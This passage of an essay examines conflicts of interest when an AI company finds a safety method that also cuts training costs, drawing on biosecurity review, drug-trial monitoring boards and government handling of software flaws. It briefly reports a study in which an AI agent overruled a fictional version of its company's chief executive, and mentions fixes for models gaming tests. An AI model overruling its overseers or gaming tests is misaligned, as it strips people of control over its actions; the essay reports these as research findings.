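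The researchers later retitled the report *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, dropping the word "Reliably". They also softened their claim that the agents preserved general capability, which now reads "largely preserving". Both corrections are small, but the second concerns the effect on capability, which a company would need to know before deciding what to do with a method.

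People could read all the agents' papers, but it would be expensive. The agents worked for at most 2,400 hours (10 failures × 5 agents × 48 hours). Chen and colleagues put the cost of running the model at about $4 an hour, or $9,600 in total, not counting the chips used for training. They paid their human researchers $150 an hour. At one hour per method, reading everything would take one person 1,660 hours, which is most of a working year, and would cost $249,000, about 26 times as much as running the agents.

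A team would more likely read only the ten winning methods, which takes a day or two. That is a sensible way to find good safety methods, but a method with a mediocre safety score and a large effect on efficiency would stay unread in the logs. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, argues that within alignment research, today's AI is best suited to running experiments, and distinguishes this from work that depends on judgement, such as deciding what to aim for and how to measure it. Working out what an unexpected result is worth probably depends on judgement too.

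### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

OpenAI's release of machine-written mathematics in October 2026 gives some idea of how checking works at this scale, though it was not safety research. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. On October 6 the company published 722 manuscripts on 372 of them. Chen's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026) reported that each result took about as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. OpenAI warned that results without a computer-checkable proof might contain errors.

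OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the withdrawals to one sign error, which broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. Some revisions repaired proofs, while others only clarified assumptions or updated a reference. Within three days, OpenAI had changed or withdrawn 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or about 2.4%.

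That is a low rate, and OpenAI acted quickly. But mathematics is about the easiest kind of research to check in bulk. A proof is either valid or not, software can verify it if someone writes it in a formal language, and an error in one manuscript harms nobody while readers look for it. No software can predict from a training method how much it will improve a model a thousand times larger.

OpenAI also did some of its checking after publication, which its spokesperson called a normal, iterative process. A group of mathematicians objected that nobody in their field had asked for the work. A company could not safely publish training methods before it finished checking them, because it cannot take back a published method the way it can retract a faulty proof.

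The sign error also matters when methods build on one another. The agents in Anthropic's August study shared their code and extended each other's ideas. If an early method was more efficient and nobody noticed, later methods could inherit the gain, and a reviewer who compared each method only with the one before it would see no improvement.

### A check that looks for gains

A company could make such gains easier to notice by having its automated check flag improvements as well as declines. The system in the August study already rejects a method if the trained model's likely range of scores on any general test lies entirely below the original model's. It could also alert a person when the range lies entirely above the original model's.

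There would be few false alarms. Suppose a method has no real effect on capability, the two ranges are equally wide 95% confidence intervals, and the errors are independent. The trained model's range then lies entirely above the original's about 0.28% of the time on each test. With three tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.0028)^3 ≈ 0.8%,

or about 14 alarms in 1,660 methods. A researcher could look into those in a week or two. For the real gains among them, the next step would be to train a model to the original level of capability and see how much compute that saved.

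Somebody would still have to choose the tests. The August study tested general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following, and a method that mainly improved long programming tasks might not change any of those scores. The check might also have missed the value of learning from human feedback, which lowered scores on several public benchmarks but made GPT-3 far more useful to customers.

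## Whether commercial value distorts the decision

With a check that flags gains, the company could learn of the 20% saving within days. Most of the people deciding what to do with it would profit from using it. They may still decide well, and OpenAI's pauses in 2026 showed that executives sometimes give up commercial advantage for safety. But when a finding is worth $200 million, neither outsiders nor the people deciding can easily tell whether a decision came from caution or self-interest.

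### What each person stands to gain

Suppose the company is worth $500 billion, a safety researcher there holds shares worth $5 million, and an executive holds 1%, worth $5 billion. A $200 million saving raises the company's value by about that amount, and each shareholder gains in proportion.

They would gain more if investors decided that the company had moved ahead of its rivals. Cyprus Mail's *Google AI shake-up puts Greek Cypriot Hassabis in top science role* (2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell 4% in August 2026 after the head of Google DeepMind stepped back and four senior figures left, when investors were already worried about a delayed model. A 1% rise for a visibly better model seems modest by comparison.

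The table also includes an accident that does $300 billion of damage, of which the company pays a tenth.

| | Gain from the saving alone | Gain if the shares rise 1% | Loss if the company pays $30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Researcher** | $2,000 | $50,000 | $300,000 |
| **Executive** | $2 million | $50 million | $300 million |
| **Trustee without shares** | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The researcher and the executive break even at the same odds, though the researcher can more easily ignore the money. If using the method raises the share price by 1%, or $5 billion in all, both come out ahead as long as the chance of the accident is below

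$5 billion / $30 billion ≈ 17%.

At that chance the expected damage is $50 billion, and $45 billion of it falls on other people.

The company may expect to pay even less than a tenth. General Motors paid $625 million for 399 claims over a faulty ignition switch, including 124 deaths, according to *On closed-door AI safety research*. Investigators could trace those deaths to a part, but they would have much more trouble tracing an AI accident to the extra capability from one training method.

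Researchers who hold shares in the company have a financial reason to use a method they invent and keep it secret, but their careers give them a reason to publish it. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* quotes an anonymous scientist who called a ban on publishing a "career killer". Neither the shares nor the career gives a researcher a reason to leave the method unused. Directors may also hold shares, or owe their seats to people who do. A paid evaluator gains nothing from the saving but could lose a contract by objecting to how the company spends it.

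Some of the pressure has little to do with money. Many people at AI companies believe their company must stay ahead to do good. In Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), the biographer Sebastian Mallaby says the classic criticism of Demis Hassabis, the DeepMind co-founder who stepped back in August, is that he is so consumed with winning the race that it distorts DeepMind's mission. Mallaby adds that this is typical of successful founders.

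The conflict of interest seems to disappear for someone who believes that whatever helps the company also helps the public. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, but they could hold this belief as sincerely as any executive.

The belief may already have affected the companies' promises. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. That change can be defended on safety grounds as well as commercial ones, so it doesn't prove that money was the reason.

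### Why motives are hard to read

The invented method's 20% saving gives the company both a private benefit from secrecy and a public reason for it, and a larger saving would strengthen both. This makes the two harder to weigh against each other than in an ordinary conflict of interest. If a company keeps its most valuable findings secret, that is weak evidence that commercial value distorted its decision, because those findings are also the most likely to speed up the field.

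*On closed-door AI safety research* lists several less obvious reasons for secrecy. A company may want customers to see it as the only safe one, or may hold a technique back until new laws make it valuable. It may hide a safety method that is too expensive to use, to avoid criticism for not using it. It may also worry that future models will learn to misbehave by reading research about misbehaviour. The post's author thinks more ordinary causes, such as the time it takes to write a paper and results too minor to publish, probably explain most unpublished safety work.

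Commercial interest can also favour openness. If one company's model blackmails a customer, other customers may come to distrust AI in general. Such failures are rare, so rivals can't easily show that their own models are safer, and each company benefits when the others fix the problem. But when a rival's model merely fails at a task, its customers switch to a better one. The invented method would prevent some failures that damage the whole industry, but it would also make training cheaper for rivals, so the commercial case for sharing it is weak.

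### Training on what the company withholds

How a company uses a secret method is better evidence of its motives than the reason it gives for keeping the method secret. Suppose it declines to publish the invented method, calling it an infohazard. If it still trains its own products with the method, it has kept the finding from its rivals without slowing itself. If it leaves the method unused, it gives up $200 million on a single run, which it would be unlikely to do if it were only pretending to be careful.

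Defenders of secrecy can reply that keeping a method from less careful rivals benefits the public, even if the company uses the method itself. If the method puts a careful company two months further ahead, the company could spend those months testing its models. Publishing the method would give up that time and bring careless companies two months closer to dangerous capabilities.

This reply depends partly on the rivals being less careful. The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade companies' safety practices on evidence collected up to June 2026. Anthropic scored 2.66 out of 4.3, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and xAI 0.65. Anthropic could fairly describe xAI as less careful, but the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is small, and keeping a method secret withholds it from both companies.

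A company worried only about careless rivals could share the method privately with careful ones, perhaps through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In March 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement through the forum to exchange information on threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability. According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, the agreement doesn't appear to cover ways of making models safer, and the public can't see how binding it is.

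The possible reasons for secrecy would therefore lead a consistent company to behave differently:

| Reason for keeping the method secret | Would the company use the saving to build more capable models? | Would it share the method with careful rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is already too fast | No | No |
| Careless rivals would misuse it | Possibly | Yes, if it trusted them to keep it secret |
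| The company wants to keep its lead | Yes | No |

The middle row is complicated because secrecy keeps both the saving and the fix for test-gaming from careless companies, which may need the fix more than anyone else. The post favors every company having the same safety techniques over risking that the least safe one wins without them.

The table also shows why the test should cover both the method and what the company does with the saving. A company that spends only $800 million on the run has fixed a fault without speeding up, but one that spends the full $1 billion keeps for itself the extra capability it called too dangerous to publish.

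Even so, a single result can mislead. A company that leaves a method unused because it failed on larger models can look restrained from outside. A company can also avoid the test honestly by calling the method a trade secret and never mentioning danger. Anthropic said it redacted much of METR's autumn study because the information could accelerate other developers, which fits both a fear of faster progress and a wish to stay ahead. Outsiders usually can't apply the test at all because they don't know which methods a company trains with.

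### Accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic

Outsiders mostly rely on staff accounts to learn what companies hold back. *On closed-door AI safety research*, published in 2025, draws on five people who had worked at OpenAI and who disagree. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that OpenAI publishes most of its work relevant to existential risk (human extinction or a comparable catastrophe). Gao later added that colleagues who tried to do the same work might feel more pressure. Steven Adler, who had left, recalled pushback on several projects that drew attention to such risks.

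The other two were unnamed. One, a former policy researcher, described a growing number of approvals and said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. The other, a former member of the technical staff, said the Superalignment team had mostly been free to publish.

These accounts may all be accurate. French-Owen was writing mainly about practical work, such as preventing hate speech and misuse, while Gao meant research on catastrophic risks, and the Superalignment team no longer existed by then. None of the five described a safety finding that OpenAI had withheld because it made models more capable. But one reader of the post suggested that companies probably don't want to publish their work on supervising very capable models, since much of it also helps make models more capable.

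The evidence about Anthropic is more favorable, but there is even less of it. In late 2023 a prominent member of its technical staff told the post's author that the company had a policy of publishing safety research even if this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. Another senior researcher later said that staff were "generally very free to publish things" but weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. Both employees are unnamed, were describing their own employer, and spoke in 2025 or earlier.

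Anthropic still seems to publish embarrassing results, though perhaps not every embarrassing detail. In July 2026 it released a study of how an AI agent behaves when it believes its employer is hiding a serious safety risk. In one simulation, the agent overruled a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) found that the company's 14,000-word post did not mention this, and that Amodei's name appeared only in the transcripts. Anthropic may have thought the name irrelevant. The study gave rivals no cheaper way to train models, so publishing it did not test whether Anthropic would give away an advantage.

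OpenAI has faced a similar complaint about its economic research. The economist Tom Cunningham left after telling colleagues that the team was under pressure to act as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. WIRED's original report relied on four anonymous sources, and OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. A paper on job losses could embarrass an AI company but would not help a rival train a model.

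Counts of published papers don't settle whether commercial value distorts the decision. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, and classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. It argues that commercial incentives steer companies away from studying the harm their products do in use. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-risk subjects such as persuasion, medical use and misinformation, but the universities' share was only 6%, although they have no such products to protect. The paper attributes part of the gap to outsiders' lack of access to the companies' data. Publication counts also can't distinguish research that a company suppressed from research that nobody did.

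### Google DeepMind's publication limits

The best-documented restrictions are at Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported on its six-month embargo, drawing on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). They described stricter vetting, more bureaucracy and a need to persuade several colleagues before publishing.

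A six-month embargo on the invented method would be worth a lot of money to DeepMind, because any rival that started a large training run during that time would pay $1 billion for a model that cost DeepMind $800 million.

The scientists had other reasons, besides the embargo, for thinking the limits were commercial. ITdaily reports that DeepMind blocked some papers that compared Gemini, Google's family of models, unfavourably with competitors. It also blocked some papers on weaknesses in other companies' systems, to avoid seeming hostile. Caution could explain that decision, since a paper on a weakness might help attackers. But a comparison showing that a rival's model is better doesn't give anyone a dangerous method. If the scientists' account is right, DeepMind blocked at least those comparisons to protect its reputation.

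DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed but said it still shared a great deal of research. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also said it was updating its rules so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider field. The published accounts of the report do not describe DeepMind justifying the embargo as protection against dangerous capabilities. If it never made that claim, training on the embargoed methods would not contradict anything it had said.

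The limits may have made it harder for DeepMind to hire and keep staff. According to figures Nolan obtained from the data company Zeki, in the second quarter of 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left, and in the third quarter of 2026 it hired about 2. Zeki's founder noted that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules. But five current and former employees gave Nolan other reasons for the recent departures, including low morale, large cash offers and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. A quarter of those who left in the past year went to Anthropic, which generally doesn't publish its own work on efficiency, so a wish for openness can't be the whole explanation.

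### Self-driving companies and their crash data

Developers of self-driving cars have a similar problem with records of crashes and near-crashes. In *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve people from twelve organisations during 2023. All twelve saw benefits in sharing the data. One pointed out that many companies were driving round the same streets near San Francisco to collect the same information. Yet the interviewees mostly did not want their own companies to share their data.

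The main obstacle to sharing the data was that competitors could learn from it how a company defines a dangerous situation, how its software learns and where its cars still fail. The data might also reveal who was legally responsible for a crash. One company had employed 600 to 700 people to label its data and did not want to give that work away. Privacy is the usual explanation, but the interviewees thought companies could deal with that, for instance by blurring faces, and Sandhaus and colleagues concluded that it might be an "excuse".

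The crash records, like the hypothetical method, contain both knowledge that would protect the public and knowledge that would help a competitor. Sandhaus and colleagues propose that companies share dangerous road scenarios but keep the designs that handle them private. The hypothetical team can't separate the two kinds of knowledge because the safety fix and the saving come from the same change to the code. Volvo had an easier choice when it let other carmakers use its seat belt patent freely, since the belt did not make a rival's cars cheaper to build.

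Twelve interviews can't show how common these attitudes are. The researchers found interviewees through personal contacts, heard only Western views and did not observe anyone at work. Safety is also a larger part of the product for self-driving car companies, which generally can't put their cars on the road until they show the cars are safe enough. AI companies sell models with known faults, so they may have less reason to keep a pure safety fix secret, though they have just as much reason to keep a cost saving secret. The study's most useful finding for AI companies is that people can sincerely want their industry to share safety knowledge and still keep their own employer's knowledge secret.

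### Recusal and pay

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is recusal, where anyone with a stake stays out of the decision. At an AI company, a strict recusal rule would exclude nearly everyone who understands the method, because so many of them hold shares. The decision would go to trustees or outsiders, who would have to rely on the excluded people for information.

A narrower rule would work better. The researchers who developed the method could give evidence and answer questions, but someone else would judge whether the fix works. The head of product could explain what a more capable model would earn, but would not decide whether to build it. This would keep the people with the strongest personal interest in a particular outcome from making the decision, though it would not address an interest that everyone involved shares.

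Changing how the deciders are paid addresses that shared interest more directly. The company could pay cash instead of shares to the few people who rule on such findings, or swap the shares they hold for a fund of many unrelated companies. In the invented example, a person with $5 million in such a fund would no longer gain $50,000 when the company's shares rose by 1%. The board would also have to avoid tying bonuses to product launches, because that would recreate the same incentive.

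Recruitment limits how far a company can take this. If competitors offer safety researchers shares that may multiply in value, a company that pays its whole safety team in cash will lose people. It could more easily pay only two or three named deciders in cash, and pay them more to compensate. They would still depend on the company for their jobs, and might still believe that it has to win. Jeff Dean, who left Google in August 2026 to start a company, suggested that the form of a business matters too. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) quotes him as saying that the new company might make decisions "not necessarily in the company's purist financial interests". Dean was talking about freedom to pursue science, but an executive who wanted to forgo the invented saving would need investors to allow the same freedom.

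### Reasons that someone can check later

Requiring written reasons takes less effort than either remedy, but a person with a conflict of interest can usually write a plausible one. "Publication could accelerate less careful developers" would fit almost any valuable method. The company should therefore also make the signer choose between the reasons for secrecy, and state whether product training will use the method and whether any rival may have it. If an executive writes that progress is too fast and then approves a more capable model, there will be a record of the contradiction.

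*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* recommends that AI companies store findings in private, time-stamped repositories, complete a questionnaire on catastrophic risk before publishing, and set up review boards drawn from their safety and security teams. Board members would often hold shares in the company, so a board alone would not remove the conflict of interest. The repository is more promising because nobody could rewrite the reasons for a decision after seeing how it turned out. It would also let researchers prove later that they had found a method first, which would undo some of the harm secrecy does to their careers.

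An outside reviewer could open the record after, say, two years. At the pace Amodei described for early 2025, efficiency would have improved 16-fold by then, so there would be little reason to keep a 1.25-fold gain secret. The reviewer could also look for patterns. The company might have a good reason for using one method it had called hazardous. But if it told everyone else that ten such methods were too dangerous to have, used them itself, and put every saving into capability, its models would have gained a combined factor of about 9.3.

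Companies may resist keeping such a record because it could help people sue them, which is also why self-driving firms guard their crash data. An entry could show that an executive knew of a danger and went ahead, so the company's lawyers may advise staff to write as little as possible. Staff could also avoid the record by describing a safety finding as ordinary capability research. *On closed-door AI safety research* predicts the same trick if governments ever require companies to publish safety work. To prevent this, the record would have to cover every training method above a certain multiplier, whichever team found it.

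## How biology, medicine and cybersecurity assign similar decisions

Even if an AI company recorded every efficient training method, someone would still have to decide what to do with each one. Some people in biology, medicine and cybersecurity already have a similar job. A virologist may find the mutations that let a flu virus spread, a drug company may learn from a trial that its drug has a side effect, and an intelligence agency may discover a flaw in software that millions of people use. In each case, whoever holds the finding has a use for it, and other people would suffer much of the harm from a bad decision.

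### The bird flu papers

In 2011, two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin. Knowing which mutations allowed this spread could help health officials recognise a dangerous strain in the wild, but it could also help somebody make one. Biologists call this dual-use research, which the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, or NSABB (2012), defined as research with a legitimate scientific purpose that people may misuse to threaten public health or national security.

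The board consists of outside experts who advise the health secretary, the director of the NIH and other agencies that fund biology research. It cannot give orders to scientists or journals. It first saw the work after the teams had submitted finished manuscripts to *Science* and *Nature*. By then the viruses existed, so it could advise only on what to publish.

In December 2011 the board decided that publishing the methods posed too great a risk to public health, MDedge reported. Paul Keim, its acting chair, wrote in *The NSABB Recommendations* (2012) that members had judged the potential harm to outweigh the benefits of the research. The government endorsed the advice and sent it to the teams and the journals. Leading flu researchers also agreed among themselves to stop such experiments, a moratorium that lasted a year, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH panel supports stronger safeguards for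 H5N1 research*.

Both teams then revised their papers to clarify the results, and the board met again on March 29 and 30, 2012. This time it voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a 12 to 6 vote for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific review and revision. The health secretary accepted the advice on April 20.

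The strongest legal obstacle came from the Dutch government, which wanted Fouchier to get an export permit before he sent the paper abroad. He first said he would submit it without one, according to CIDRAP's *Biosecurity Issues*, but later applied and got the permit. Both papers appeared by the end of June.

The board changed its mind in a little over three months, and six members still disagreed about one of the papers. It may have been too cautious in December or too lenient in March. Either way, specialists with complete manuscripts found it hard to judge how useful a finding would be to an attacker, which suggests that an AI company's reviewers would struggle to judge a training method from a summary. The board also relied on the two scientists who had the most to gain from publication to explain what their papers meant. But it published its votes, so outsiders could see how divided it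 was. No AI company has published anything comparable about a withheld method.

### Biology's rules since 2012

The obvious lesson was to start reviewing earlier. On March 29, the day the board began its second meeting, the government issued a policy that required agencies to review the dual-use research they were funding. In 2014, new rules extended the duty to universities and other institutions. Researchers who worked with any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins had to tell a committee at their institution, which judged whether the work might have one of seven listed effects, such as making a pathogen easier to transmit.

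If the institution's committee found that the research might pose a risk, it worked with the funding agency on a plan to reduce that risk. The agency had to approve the plan, so it had the final decision. Committee members who worked on the project or had a direct financial interest in it had to step aside, except to answer questions.

The government issued a broader policy in 2024, which was to take effect on May 6, 2025. One day before that, President Trump signed an executive order telling the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, as the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* explains. The order also called for an end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries without adequate oversight, and for a suspension of such research in the United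 States until the new policy was ready. (Gain-of-function experiments give an organism new or stronger abilities.)

On June 18, before the new policy was out, the NIH told every institution it funded to review its projects and report any that met the definition by June 30, according to Elliott (2025). Universities had 12 days to classify their research, although the advisory board had needed months to assess similar research in two papers.

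The administration justified the order partly by arguing that the older rules lacked enforcement, transparency and oversight from above. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) also accuses researchers of not acknowledging the harm their work could do. Critics of letting AI safety researchers decide could make the same complaint, since biology's rules relied on scientists to notice that their own projects needed review. But the speed of the change is also a warning, because institutions had spent a year preparing for a policy that the government sent back for revision the day before it was due to start.

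### Why a drug company may not see its own trial

In a large drug trial, patients and their doctors usually don't know who is getting the new drug, and the company that sponsors the trial doesn't see the results for each group while the trial is running. An independent statistician shows those results to a data and safety monitoring board on dates fixed before the trial begins. The board is usually a small group of doctors and at least one statistician. The sponsor appoints and pays the board's members but does not employ them. The board can recommend continuing, changing or stopping the trial, but the sponsor makes the decision.

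Keeping interim results from the sponsor protects the evidence. If the company's staff knew that the drug was ahead, they might recruit different patients or count doubtful cases differently. They might also stop the trial when the results happened to look good. Suppose a drug has no effect and the sponsor's test has a 5% chance of a false positive when run once, at the end. If the sponsor instead runs the test five times at even intervals and stops at the first apparently significant result, the chance rises to about 14%. Many trials therefore have a much stricter threshold for stopping early, such as a result that chance alone would produce less than once in a thousand trials.

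A safety team that keeps testing a training method until the multiplier looks right has the same problem and can deal with it the same way, by stating before it runs any experiments which one will count.

### The VIGOR trial

Merck's VIGOR trial tested whether its painkiller Vioxx was easier on the stomach than an older drug, naproxen. It began in 1999 and enrolled about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Merck appointed Michael Weinblatt, a rheumatologist at a Boston hospital, to chair the safety board. Weinblatt and his wife owned $73,000 of Merck stock when he became chair, according to a 2006 NPR report quoted by the blog Health Care Renewal (2006). Weinblatt replied that he had always used his independent medical judgement and believed he had followed the rules as best he could.

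He had a fairly small amount of money at stake. When Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, its shares fell by about 27% in a day, which would have cost the owner of $73,000 in stock roughly $20,000. There is no evidence that the shares changed any of his decisions. But the board had to make a close decision, and even a small stake makes other people doubt the result when a decision is close.

The board found it needed to look at heart problems as well as stomach problems. The trial had no placebo group, so a difference in heart problems between the Vioxx and naproxen groups could mean that Vioxx harmed the heart or that naproxen protected it. Curt Furberg, a drug-safety researcher, objected that there was no evidence for the protective effect. The trial continued to its planned end.

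The board also set a date after which new heart problems would not count, according to a clinical researcher named Schnitzer in Pharm Exec's *Thought Leader Scientific Expression*. Three heart attacks among Vioxx patients came after that date, and the published article left them out. Including them would have raised the Vioxx count from 17 to 20, compared with 4 for naproxen.

Merck finished the trial in March 2000 and gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the findings in June, but the warning on the label did not change until April 2002. At a Senate Finance Committee hearing, a senator complained that Merck had marketed Vioxx aggressively during those 22 months, knowing that most doctors and patients were unaware of the risk. But a review that Merck's directors commissioned, which took 20 months and cost about $21 million, concluded that management had "acted with integrity", though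 it criticised some of the promotion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue*.

Whoever is right, most of the delay came after the safety board had finished its work. The board had authority over the trial but not over what Merck later told doctors. An AI company that copied this arrangement would have to decide whether its reviewers' job ends once they have checked the method or continues until the company has used the saving.

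Another Vioxx trial had no such board. Psaty and Kronmal (2008) studied Merck's trials of the drug in people with Alzheimer's disease or milder memory problems. One analysis found that patients on Vioxx died at about three times the rate of those on a placebo, but Merck did not promptly give it to the FDA or the public. Merck's July 2001 report to the FDA left out deaths that occurred after patients had stopped taking the drug. Without those deaths, the rates were 2.7% for patients on Vioxx and 1.6% for those on a placebo, a ratio of about 1.7.

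When the FDA asked questions that December, Merck revealed that one of the trials, protocol 078, had no monitoring board, so nobody outside the company could have chosen the more worrying analysis and insisted on it. This case suggests that having no board was worse than having a flawed one, as VIGOR did.

The FDA requires monitoring boards in only a few kinds of trial and recommends them in others. Its 2006 guidance advises sponsors not to appoint people with a significant financial interest in the outcome. That advice is easier to follow in medicine than at an AI company, because a sponsor can look for a board chair at any university hospital.

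### Software flaws that the government may keep

Intelligence agencies look for software flaws that the makers don't know about. When an agency finds one, it can tell the maker, who can then repair the flaw and protect everyone who uses the product. Or it can keep the flaw secret, use it to break into a target's computers, and hope that nobody else finds it. The US government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

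The process became fairly public in November 2017, when the White House released its charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*. An agency must submit any newly discovered flaw that is not publicly known, and recommend disclosing or restricting it. Other agencies are notified within one business day. They have five business days to object and seven more to settle their differences, so a disputed flaw can be ready for a decision in under three weeks.

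If US government agencies can't agree on whether to keep a software flaw secret or have it repaired, an Equities Review Board votes. The board meets monthly and has members from ten departments and agencies. The Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the Department of Justice have reasons to keep flaws secret, while the Treasury and the Commerce Department mostly have reasons to get them repaired. A member that loses the vote can appeal to the National Security Council. No member comes from a software company or represents the public directly.

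The charter's default is to disclose a flaw unless an agency can demonstrate an "overriding interest" in using it. Each year, the board must reconsider every flaw it keeps secret. If an agency learns that attackers are already using one, discussions must begin by the next business day. The board can also choose an option between disclosure and secrecy, such as limiting how the government uses a flaw or telling certain organisations how to protect themselves without revealing it.

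### The National Security Agency's two jobs

The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks into foreign networks and also protects American ones. It is also the secretariat of the equities process, which passes on submissions, organises the discussions and keeps the records. The NSA takes charge of submitting any flaw in equipment it has certified.

The Intercept's *Ex-White House Officials Criticize Vague Rules Around Disclosure of Hacking Tools* (2016) reported that two former White House officials, Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake, questioned whether an agency with two conflicting missions could be neutral. The charter, which appeared later, requires the secretariat to act neutrally and independently, and allows the White House to give the job to another agency. It doesn't explain how anyone would detect bias in the secretariat. The person who keeps the list at an AI company would have the same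 influence over what the reviewers see, even without a vote.

Agencies can also avoid the board. The charter exempts some flaws that are covered by agreements with partners or connected with sensitive operations. The agency reports these directly to the board's chair, and the other members learn only how many there are. Schwartz and Knake wanted to forbid the government from signing nondisclosure agreements when it buys hacking tools, because such an agreement can rule out disclosing a flaw before anyone has reviewed it.

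Keeping a flaw secret is dangerous if somebody steals it. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the NSA's hacking tools. Jason Healey noted in a study for Columbia University's school of international affairs that some of the tools exploited flaws in security products from Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet that many American companies relied on. The following year, attackers used a leaked NSA tool in WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted British hospitals. The Washington Times (2017) described the charter's release as a response to growing concern about such losses.

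### What the published figures reveal

Rob Joyce, the White House official who released the charter, predicted that people would write "breathless claims" about massive stockpiles of flaws and promised annual figures to refute them (statement reproduced in Sauter, 2017, *Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter*). The public first saw an official count about seven years later, after Congress had required reporting by law and Senator Ron Wyden had published the unclassified part of the report.

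ODNI, the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, reports in its *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* that the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year. Of these, 29 were new and 10 had first been submitted by agencies in earlier years. So about a quarter of the disclosures came from looking again at old cases, which is good evidence for setting a date to reconsider.

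The figures can't settle Joyce's argument about stockpiles. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* explains that Congress receives the number of flaws submitted and the number excluded from review only in a classified report. The NSA said in 2015 that it had historically disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its own review. If the same rate applied to the 29 new disclosures in 2023, the government would have kept about three others (29 / 0.91 ≈ 32), but no public number confirms this. The government also doesn't know how many of the 39 flaws the makers repaired, because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information.

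An AI company could publish how many findings it reviewed, how many it used, how many it withheld from product training or publication, and how many decisions it later reversed, all without revealing any method. If it published only the number of safety methods it had shared, outsiders would not know how many it had withheld, just as readers of the government's report don't.

### What an AI company could copy

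The three arrangements have different purposes, but they share some features that an AI company could adopt:

| | What starts a review | What happens if nobody makes a case against it | What gives the rules force |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dual-use biology** | A listed pathogen or effect | Scientists publish the work | Federal grants |
| **Drug trials** | A date fixed before the trial | The trial continues as planned | Approval to sell the drug |
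| **Software flaws** | A flaw that is new and not public | The agency tells the software's maker | Orders from the White House |

All of these reviews can start before anyone has estimated what the finding is worth. A laboratory knows whether it works with a listed virus, and an interim analysis happens on a set date whether or not anyone is worried. By contrast, a rule for multipliers above 1.2 works only if somebody measures the multiplier and reports it honestly. An AI company could add a trigger that needs no measurement. Before each large training run, it would list every change to its training methods since the previous large run and mark those that came from safety research. The invented method would be on the list even if nobody had noticed the saving.

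The list could be long. Healey and Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, argue in *After the Flood* (2026) that AI will find so many software flaws that the government must change its process for deciding which ones to keep secret. The equities board disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, or about three per monthly meeting. If it had to consider, over a year, the 1,660 methods that AI agents produced in Anthropic's August study, it would face about 138 at each meeting. Listing only the changes about to enter product training would keep the work manageable, because a company adopts far fewer methods than its agents propose.

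Medicine usually handles conflicts of interest by choosing committee members with nothing at stake. That is harder for an AI company, because so many of the people who understand its training hold shares. The equities process instead gives votes to agencies with opposing aims, which may suit an AI company better. The company could give a vote to the people who monitor its models or defend its networks, since a more capable model makes their work harder. Their votes would balance the head of product's, but would not offset the interest they all have as shareholders.

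At present, a cheaper training method goes into the next run unless somebody objects, so it is adopted by default when everyone is too busy to consider it. If the company modelled its rule on the equities process, anyone who wanted to spend the saving on more capability would have to justify it. The company would reconsider a refusal each year, or sooner if there were signs that a rival had found the method.

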